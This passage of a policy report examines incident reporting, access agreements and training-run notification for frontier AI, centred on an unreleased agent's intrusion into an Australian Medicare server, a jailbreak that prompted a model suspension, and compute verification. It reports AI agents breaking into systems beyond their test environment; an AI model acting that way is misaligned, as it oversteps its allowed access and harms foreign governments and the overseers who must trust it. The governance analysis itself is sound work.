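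The European rules come closer to covering the event, since the code of practice lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories should report within five days. But the rules may not apply to this model, because the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market and this one was unreleased. It would also be hard to fit a few files of Australian health statistics into the Act's own list of serious incidents. The Act does allow European authorities to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, so the AI Office could lawfully have passed a report to Australian regulators if the two sides had an arrangement for doing so.

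China has the shortest deadlines of the four, but its measures put the duty to report on whoever operates the affected network in China. If a Chinese developer's agent had broken into the Medicare portal, the damaged server would have been in Australia and the developer's own network would have been working normally. The developer could plausibly have concluded that it had nothing to report, and the Chinese government might have learned of the intrusion from Australia.

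All four laws send information to the government that made them, about harm that government considers serious. Most of their triggers don't cover a minor intrusion against a foreign victim, although minor intrusions may be the best early evidence of the worse harm an agent could do to another target. Albanese made a similar point when he called the incident minor for personal privacy but warned of more serious implications in other areas.

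The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, five days after Albanese's announcement, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed an accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might notice that a company had failed to disclose an incident for a month. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and none of these measures gives a foreign government a right to be told about incidents.

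### Did the United States owe Australia a warning?

General international law might impose the duty that these statutes lack. The classic authority is the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with heavy loss of life. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the approaching ships. It relied partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

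Australia's first obstacle is the word "knowingly". The judges accepted that a government's control of a territory does not prove it knows everything that happens there. They inferred Albania's knowledge from circumstances, notably that it kept a close watch on the strait and that its lookouts should have seen the minelaying. They also allowed a victim state to rely more freely on such inferences, because it cannot collect evidence on foreign territory. But the evidence of OpenAI's intrusion was in the company's records, and even the company missed it for almost two months. A company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's, so Australia would need some sign that officials in Washington had learned of the intrusion.

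The timing also weakens Australia's case. Albania could have prevented the explosions by warning the ships, but the agent had left its file on the Medicare server weeks before OpenAI noticed. A warning in August could still have helped Australia close the flaw before a criminal found it, but the flaw was in an Australian server and nobody in the United States had created it. Australia would have a stronger case if American officials knew that an agent was still running and trying to get into other Australian systems.

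States also disagree about which rights a remote intrusion violates. Some hold that breaking into a government's computers can breach its sovereignty, while the United Kingdom has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that can be breached in cyberspace. In 2015, government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts committed with information technology. A second group kept the norm in 2021 and added that an affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes. Australia needed notice from the other state, and an affected state can give notice only once it has noticed the intrusion.

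The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out more detailed duties in its 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles apply to risky activities on a state's territory whether the government or a company carries them out, so private conduct is less of a problem here. Under them, the government should require authorisation for such activities. If an assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the government must notify the states likely to suffer it. In an emergency, it must notify them without delay, by the fastest means it has, and give them all the relevant information available.

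On paper this is close to what Albanese wanted, but the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The natural examples are chemical plants and dams. An agent that copies statistics has no physical consequences in the ordinary sense. One that shut down a hospital's power supply might, and a government could then argue that the articles applied. The duty to notify in advance is also hard to carry out, because an agent with internet access could end up in any country, whereas a dam threatens the countries downstream. The articles are also not a treaty, so they bind states only as far as they reflect customary law. They also allow a government to withhold information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets.

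Australia probably could not have shown that the United States owed it a warning about the June intrusion. Such a claim would be much stronger against a government that knew an agent on its territory was about to cause physical damage in another country and said nothing.

### What a government must collect before it can warn anyone

A domestic reporting rule meant to support warnings to other states needs a low enough trigger. Triolo suggested unauthorised access by an agent as the trigger for the US-China channel, and this would have covered the Medicare intrusion if the rule applied to systems in any country. The rule must also cover unreleased models, since OpenAI's agent was still under evaluation. Reporting incidents is a separate duty from telling the government that a training run is taking place, because a company could report every run without disclosing what the model did during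 it.

Deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days in which nobody had looked. To prevent such a gap, developers would have to keep records of what their agents do outside the test environment and check them promptly. Searching the records afterwards is expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. The 48-hour notice to New South Wales suggests that monitoring during the run works much better, though that is a single case and the evidence comes from OpenAI.

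The first report could be short, with the date of the access and the same few facts that a useful message between governments would contain, and the developer could send its analysis of the causes later. Kwon's reason for waiting was that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts. That reason is much weaker if the law expects the first report to be incomplete and does not punish honest mistakes in it.

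The receiving agency also needs legal permission to pass the information abroad, and it needs to know whom to call. A named office to receive reports, staffed at night, would have cut more than a week from Australia's own nine-day delay at very little cost.

Australia may not want to wait for other governments to build all this. It is considering requiring AI companies to notify it of incidents rapidly and directly, without going through the developer's home government. That could work well with OpenAI, which has customers in Australia and sent an executive to apologise, but it would work less well with a developer that has no business there. If such a company's agent broke into an Australian system, Australia would again have to detect the intrusion itself or depend on a foreign government being willing to report it.

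## Agreements on access to chips and models, and how much of them is published

Several kinds of document set the terms on which a country gets foreign AI chips or models. Two governments may agree a framework, the supplier's government then issues export licences or changes its regulations, and companies sign contracts for hardware, buildings and cloud services. Governments publish some of these documents and keep others secret, so outsiders usually see only part of a deal.

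Together, the documents set how many chips the customer may buy, where the data centres will be, and who will own and run them. The supplier may demand security measures, such as audits and checks on who rents the machines, and may want investment in its own economy in return. Other terms cover who may use the chips or the model and when the supplier may withdraw them. Withdrawal matters a great deal to a country whose banks or ministries depend on a foreign model.

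### The United Arab Emirates deal

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI partnership when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The main official text, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four short paragraphs long. The two governments promised a one-gigawatt data centre as the first part of a five-gigawatt campus, "robust US security standards", easier investment by Emirati funds in the United States, and a working group within 30 days. They did not specify a number of chips or mention withdrawal. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) matches the American version, whereas the United States and China published different texts on their incident channel.

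According to the US Department of Commerce's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Abu Dhabi company G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centres. Only large US cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power. UAE Perspectives (2025) described security arrangements that included regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments, but not the standard the auditors would apply.

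The chip quantities reported for the US-UAE deal came from anonymous sources. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg report, said the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027, under a deal still being negotiated. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) said that the arrangement might last until 2030 and that G42 would receive 100,000 of the chips each year. GuruFocus' *Nvidia (NVDA) Set to Export 500,000 AI Chips Annually to UAE* described a draft condition that G42 build another data centre for each one it built in the UAE. The United States later licensed several billion dollars' worth of exports after the UAE committed a "reciprocal investment amount", according to TechInformed, which cited Reuters, which cited Bloomberg. None of these reports gives the size of that commitment.

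The most precise disclosure came more than a year later, in July 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule naming who in the UAE could receive advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. The list includes OpenAI but not Anthropic. G42 and its affiliate Core42 also qualify, but only until 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies or BIS approves them again. The rule does not specify what would make G42 a US company.

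Any government can now read which Emirati companies qualify and when their approval expires, but it would learn less about how to qualify itself. BIS judges each new applicant on US security and foreign policy interests and on its record of compliance, and National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) called the approval process "undefined". The rule also contains no limit on quantity. If the reported annual limit still applies to companies that no longer need a licence, it must be in another document.

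### June 2026: three days from release to suspension

A supplier can withdraw a model much faster than a chip, because it can switch the model off remotely. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a limited group of organisations. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals.

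*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department issued the order, and describes it as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

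The government was apparently concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and objected that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Two days before the order, the company had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. The Pentagon's chief information officer defended the decision on national security grounds and said that it protected "international partners and allies", among others.

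The order nevertheless cut off those allies' citizens on the same terms as everybody else. It is unclear whether Washington warned any allied government beforehand. Even a government with good contacts at Anthropic would have had little time to prepare, because the company said it had to disable the models immediately.

The suspension was temporary. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). The talks on restoring access were therefore between an American company and its own government, and a foreign ministry that used Fable 5 had no part in them. Because Anthropic had seen no detailed written case, its customers had no written standard for judging when the model might return. An access agreement with a clause on withdrawal could have given the ministry a right to an explanation, though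 probably not a right to keep the model.

### November 2026: chips that stay put and customers who log in

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. BIS moved to close this gap with a rule filed on 16 November and effective three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power.

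The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much computing a group of chips can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in place can also come under the rule if the data centre starts renting them to such customers. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

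BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered recipients are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The affected country has no part in that procedure.

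The rule sends a lot of information to Washington. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian operator may therefore have to tell an American supplier more about its customers than it tells its own government. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give his government at least some of the same information.

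WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed a bill the bureau supported that would give it control over remote access. A court might therefore strike down part of the rule, so even a foreign government that read it carefully could be wrong about the terms a year later.

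BIS used the same rule to repeal a Biden-era regulation from January 2025 that set out access terms in much more detail. That regulation capped most countries at 790 million units through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100 chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. Eighteen allies and partners had no cap. The government never enforced the regulation, but every customer could see its own allowance and everyone else's. The Trump administration replaced it with separate deals, and the UAE's reported allowance comes from the press.

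The repeal also removed an export control on the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS gave itself a new power to tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for particular customers or destinations. Such a letter could change a foreign country's access without anyone there seeing it.

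### The duties to publish

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. The drafters wanted to prevent secret alliances, which many people blamed for the First World War. The only sanction for failing to register an agreement is that its parties cannot invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

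This is milder than the League of Nations Covenant, under which a treaty was not binding until the League had registered it. In 1994, in a case between Qatar and Bahrain, the Court confirmed that an unregistered agreement still binds the parties. Governments that never intend to bring a dispute over chips to the Court therefore lose almost nothing by keeping an agreement secret.

Article 102 of the UN Charter applies only to binding agreements, so governments can avoid its registration requirement by making a non-binding political promise instead. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. In Qatar v. Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. The UAE framework is probably non-binding, because it mostly describes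 plans and sets no precise obligations.

The US Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive branch to send Congress the international agreements that it does not submit to the Senate as treaties. In December 2022 Congress extended the act to some non-binding instruments, with effect from September 2023. The State Department must now report to Congress each month, and periodically publish, any covered non-binding instrument that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The chair or senior opposition member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can also bring an instrument under the act by requesting it in writing. Congress receives classified texts, but they are not published. The act does not cover non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

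These duties cover only some of the documents in an access deal:

| Document | Register with the UN? | Publish under US law? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement between governments | Yes | Yes, within 120 days, with exceptions such as classified text | None in the cases above |
| Non-binding instrument | No | Only if significant or requested by a senior committee member, with exceptions | UAE framework, probably |
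| Export regulation | No | Yes | UAE rule of July 2026; remote-access rule |
| Export licence | No | No, the law generally keeps it confidential | Chip licences for the UAE |
| Order or letter to one company | No | No general duty | Suspension of Fable 5 |
| Contract between companies | No | No general duty | Purchases by G42 |

The law is also a poor guide to what officials disclose. In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), three American law professors, Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, examined how the older version of the act worked in practice. They used freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit to get the memos that the State Department had sent to Congress with more than 5,000 agreements between 1989 and 2017. They found serious failures in reporting and publication, and many of the memos cited weak legal authority for the agreement.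 The memos cannot show how many agreements officials never reported.

*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), by the same authors, examines political promises. They built two databases, one of joint statements and communiqués and one of more formal non-binding agreements, which together hold more than 3,000 texts. The executive branch had no central record of such agreements, so the true number is probably higher. Both studies mostly cover the years before the 2023 reform, so they cannot show whether it has worked. They do show that officials often failed to disclose agreements to their own legislature, which, unlike a foreign government, controls their budgets and can summon them to explain.

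### For and against secret terms

Secrecy protects the supplier's bargaining position and the details of its safeguards. It may also make some deals possible, because some customers might refuse to sign a public agreement. For example, a government may accept foreign inspectors at a prestigious national project more easily if its voters and neighbours don't know about them.

The Biden-era caps give this argument some support. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop them, it complained that they downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. A public ranking can offend governments that would have accepted the same limit in private.

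Secrecy can weaken safeguards, however. Suppose American negotiators want a customer to accept audits, and the customer replies that a Chinese supplier has asked for none. If the Chinese terms are secret, the Americans cannot check this and may drop a demand they could have kept. Publishing the terms would expose a bluff, but it would also show competitors which safeguards to leave out of their own offers. Publication therefore helps most where suppliers have already agreed on minimum safeguards.

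Accountability is another reason to publish. In February 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Senate to condemn and reverse the UAE chip deal. *Warren Leads Charge to Undo $500 Billion Secret Deal* (2026), published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a member of Abu Dhabi's royal family had secretly backed a $500 million investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company months before the deal. With the full terms, senators could compare the deal with what other customers received, though the terms would not prove whether the investment influenced it.

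These agreements also affect third countries. The Commerce Department expects the Abu Dhabi campus to serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of it. Companies in India or Kenya may come to depend on computing power that the United States and the UAE can restrict under terms the Indian and Kenyan governments never saw.

Site plans, security details and prices in access agreements should stay confidential. Approved users and expiry dates need not, since the United States published both in July 2026 and the deal survived. Governments could probably also publish the grounds for withdrawal, because doing so would not reveal site details or prices. Total quantities are a harder case because they are what the next customer most wants to know.

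### Telling another government in confidence

A government can also give another government the terms without publishing them. Members of some export-control groups already notify each other confidentially when they refuse a sale. A confidential notice can contain details that would be dangerous to publish, and it can arrive before a decision takes effect. However, parliaments, companies and any country not on the list of recipients get no information from it.

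The UAE's nuclear trade with the United States offers an example. In a 2009 cooperation agreement, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. In return, the United States promised in an agreed minute to give it terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the United States must give the UAE full details on request, as far as US law and the agreement with the neighbour allow, and consult the UAE about amending their own agreement.

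A proposed US nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia may test this promise. Trump sent the agreement to Congress in August 2026, and it does not bar enrichment or reprocessing. Eighteen senators have asked him to release all of it, including two classified side letters, according to Reuters' *US senators call for release of more information*. The UAE already knows from public reports that the Saudi terms are looser, so it knows enough to ask. But if the US has promised Saudi Arabia to keep the side letters secret, the exception in the minute may allow it to withhold them from the UAE too.

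An AI access agreement could include a similar promise and require notice before withdrawal. In June, Washington could have told allied governments a few hours ahead that Fable 5 would go offline, without describing the jailbreak. Hospitals and ministries would have had time to switch to another model. The main risk is that someone who learned of the deadline would use the jailbreak while it still worked, so in an emergency the notice might have to go out at the same time as the order.

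## Proposals for advance notice of large training runs

A developer has to reserve chips, buildings and electricity well before it starts a large training run, so its government could tell other governments about the run before the model exists. No agreement in force requires governments to do this. Developers must already give such notice to the European Commission, and for a time they had to give it to the US government. Researchers have proposed that states give each other similar notice.

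### The notice developers owe at home

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will.

Developers usually know in advance how much compute a training run will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask them to estimate the total before the main run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks for giving notice start then, so the notice may arrive before training begins.

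The Commission wants the notice to give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and to explain how the developer calculated it. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent. They do not list a start date or location among the notice's contents. A developer has to describe the model's expected abilities only if it argues that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

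The EU's notice requirement applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. European officials may therefore hear about an American or Chinese training run in advance, but governments outside the EU have no right to see the notice.

The Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters that officials had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor released models (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Arab48 reported that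 Chinese companies were among the recipients.

Virkkunen described questions about safeguards rather than planned runs, but the Commission could use the same powers to support the duty to notify. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If it discovers a model that nobody reported to it, it can classify the model as a systemic risk and fine the developer.

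The United States required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked the rule in January 2025. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) lists four kinds of duty that were emerging at the time: notifying the government before a frontier run, describing the security around it, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Belfield hoped to build an international system on rules like these.

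### Proposals for notice between states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI because it fears human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for MIRI and sketches six stages, with the treaty taking effect in the fourth.

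In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. They would also exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, as well as the location and capacity of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. Negotiations on limits would begin only in the third stage, so a government could stop after the second stage without giving up any training.

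Scher and colleagues call this sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They do not specify the threshold for notice, how far ahead a government should give it or what it should contain. The second stage also includes secure communication between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Washington and Beijing promised a similar channel for incidents in September 2026, so they have already agreed in principle to a small part of that stage.

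The draft treaty is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to report every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is already over the limit, so the treaty would prohibit today's frontier runs.

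Each report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, so the scheme would be a licensing system rather than advance notice.

An earlier draft on the website If Anyone Builds It was milder. An international agency would have had 30 days to respond, with the option to extend that period, and its silence would have counted as approval. The agency would also have kept the reports confidential unless it found a violation. In the later version, the international body shares them with the United States and China.

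Under Belfield's proposal, companies would first notify their own governments of planned frontier runs. Regulators might later require a risk assessment or even approval for each run. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Under a companion agreement, only states whose systems the agency had certified could import advanced chips.

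If access to chips depended on giving notice, governments would have a reason to take part even without a court to enforce it. This would work best on countries that have to buy their chips. It would be less effective with the United States, which could hardly be denied chips that its own companies design, and with China, which already faces American export controls.

| Scheme | Threshold | Timing | Content | Recipient |
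|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing the model will cross it | FLOP estimate and method | European Commission |
| US executive order, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Before the run | The run, its security and later test results | US government |
| Scher and colleagues, second stage | To be agreed | In advance | Not specified | The other government |
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | 10²² FLOP, with a ban above 10²⁴ | Before the run, with approval | Code, data and FLOP estimate | International body, which informs the US and China |
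| Belfield | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Before the run | Notice, later a risk assessment | The company's own government, monitored by an international agency |

### How big a run is, and how quickly a threshold ages

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating training compute from hardware, C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips achieve on average.

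Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100:

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run would use about 31 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and three times the old American threshold of 10²⁶. It would pass the EU threshold on its third day and the American one on its 29th. If a rule required notice within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold, the notice might not arrive until day 43, almost halfway through the run. An agreement meant to give advance notice therefore has to count the notice period from when the developer plans the run.

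A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. A few weeks after that, a developer could train an equally capable model without reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

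Progress is also uneven. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If someone made a similar discovery, a threshold that looked safe could be far too high within a year.

Developers keep buying more and faster chips, so more runs cross any fixed threshold. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few systems at the frontier. Scher and colleagues' reasoning supports lowering it, because a dangerous capability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year.

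Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what governments want to learn. They should raise it if they want to follow who is building the largest models. To learn who could build a model with a particular hacking ability, they would have to lower it, and would soon receive notices from universities and small companies. I expect a rising threshold to be more practical for a first agreement between rivals, since Belfield thinks only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each.

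Somebody must be able to change the threshold without renegotiating the whole agreement. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold through secondary legislation. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

### What a compute trigger misses

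Much of a model's ability can come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for successful attempts at tasks such as fixing software. This follows pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. The Commission counts the computation used in both towards the total and treats the result as the same model. But a developer that has already notified the Commission of a model does not cross the threshold again when it adds another round of training, even if that round teaches the model to break into computers. An agreement between states could require a second notice when later training adds, for example, a tenth to the original total.

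Distillation, in which a large model helps train a smaller one, creates another gap. The guidelines do not require a developer to count the computation used to train the larger model. The smaller model may therefore fall below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a training run far above that threshold.

Internal use is harder to cover, because the AI Act exempts models still in research, development or prototyping. Zhang Ying, in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that this exemption may cover the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face. The Commission still expects notice during training if the developer plans to sell the model. The gap is therefore widest for models that a company plans to keep for itself, perhaps to speed up its own research, and its rivals would badly want to know about them.

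Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each problem. If a company gives its model ten times as much computation per task, the training total stays the same, so nobody has to send a notice. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that agreements based on training compute could become less effective.

### Triggers based on capability or spending

A capability trigger would be hard to use for advance notice, though it seems more natural because governments care about what a model can do. They could agree, for example, to report any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. But Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do, and Belfield notes that developers sometimes discover a capability only after release. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could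 also test less.

A capability trigger cannot replace advance notice of a run, but it could prompt a second notice. A government might report the run when the developer commits the chips, then report again when a test during training shows an ability that states have agreed to report. The second notice would also cover abilities that came from reinforcement learning or from running the model longer. It should be due before the developer starts using the model internally, because the most sensitive period begins then.

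Developers know their spending in advance, and it can include reinforcement learning, data and failed experiments that a FLOP count leaves out. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, combined the two measures. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train.

Costs are a poor basis for comparing countries, however. The example run uses 216 million chip-hours, which cost about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour and half as much at $1, although the model is identical. A company that owns its chips has to decide how much of their price to assign to each run, and a government can subsidise the electricity. Foreign inspectors can count chips but would have to trust the accounts. Spending might still help exclude small developers after FLOP has identified the large runs.

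### How another state could check a declaration

If China declared a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, American officials would want to know whether the run was as described and whether China was carrying out another, undeclared run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate these two tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the US research organisation RAND. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one fails, the others can still work.

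| Layer | How it could check a run | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features exist, but serious technical and security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared run | Taps and methods of analysis need development |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total chip use, and a trusted cluster repeats parts of the run | Sensors, methods and trusted clusters need development |
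| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report hidden or falsely described runs | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Possible with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Available now, but adversarial and hard for third parties to confirm |

Officials could begin with sales and shipping records, which show how many advanced chips a country has received. Inspectors can also visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could do this immediately if the host let inspectors in. The count also puts a ceiling on computation. With 100,000 chips like those in the example, nobody can do much more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days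 without higher utilisation.

Power use shows whether the chips are working. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw at least a kilowatt, the example site needs at least 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. A long period of steady, heavy use would fit a declared training run, but it could also come from answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government could disguise one kind of work as the other.

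Inspectors would therefore need what researchers call compute accounting. They would add up all the chip-hours available at a site, subtract those whose use they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder could hide a forbidden or undeclared run. To confirm a use, they might rerun small parts of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust and compare the results.

A higher threshold means fewer runs are disclosed, but it is much easier to verify. Suppose the operator of the example site can prove that it spent 200 million of its 216 million chip-hours serving customers. The unexplained 16 million, about 7 per cent, would be enough for a run of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly a third of the total. Inspectors with imperfect measurements could plausibly notice that a third was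 missing, but 7 per cent could fall within the measurement error.

Undeclared sites are the hardest problem for advance notice. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A developer could also split a 100,000-chip run across twenty sites of 5,000 chips each, and just one of those sites could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to relying on finding secret sites.

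Governments already have some of the necessary tools. The EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and the American export rule of November 2026 requires some chip suppliers to send monthly reports. Two governments could add lists of their large data centres and visits to count chips, using existing methods. These steps would make a very large run riskier to hide but could not prove that none was taking place.

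On-site measurement that reveals what chips are doing without exposing the model still needs research. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of development. They were more hopeful about placing a secure processor beside each chip. They thought engineers might design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing hardware. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms inside the chips and expected those mechanisms to take another two to five years. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but warned that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have built and attacked those layers.

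### Would a notice reveal a lead or invite theft?

Besides revealing a lead and perhaps speeding up the race, a notice could help a rival plan a theft. If it gave the place and date of a run, thieves would know when to try. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

Governments could reduce the first danger by reporting only a range, which for the example run would be 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold difference in computation equals about two years of progress, so other states would learn little from the range about who is ahead. A foreign intelligence agency that knew the number of chips and the dates could already make a better estimate. If it assumed utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, it would estimate 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

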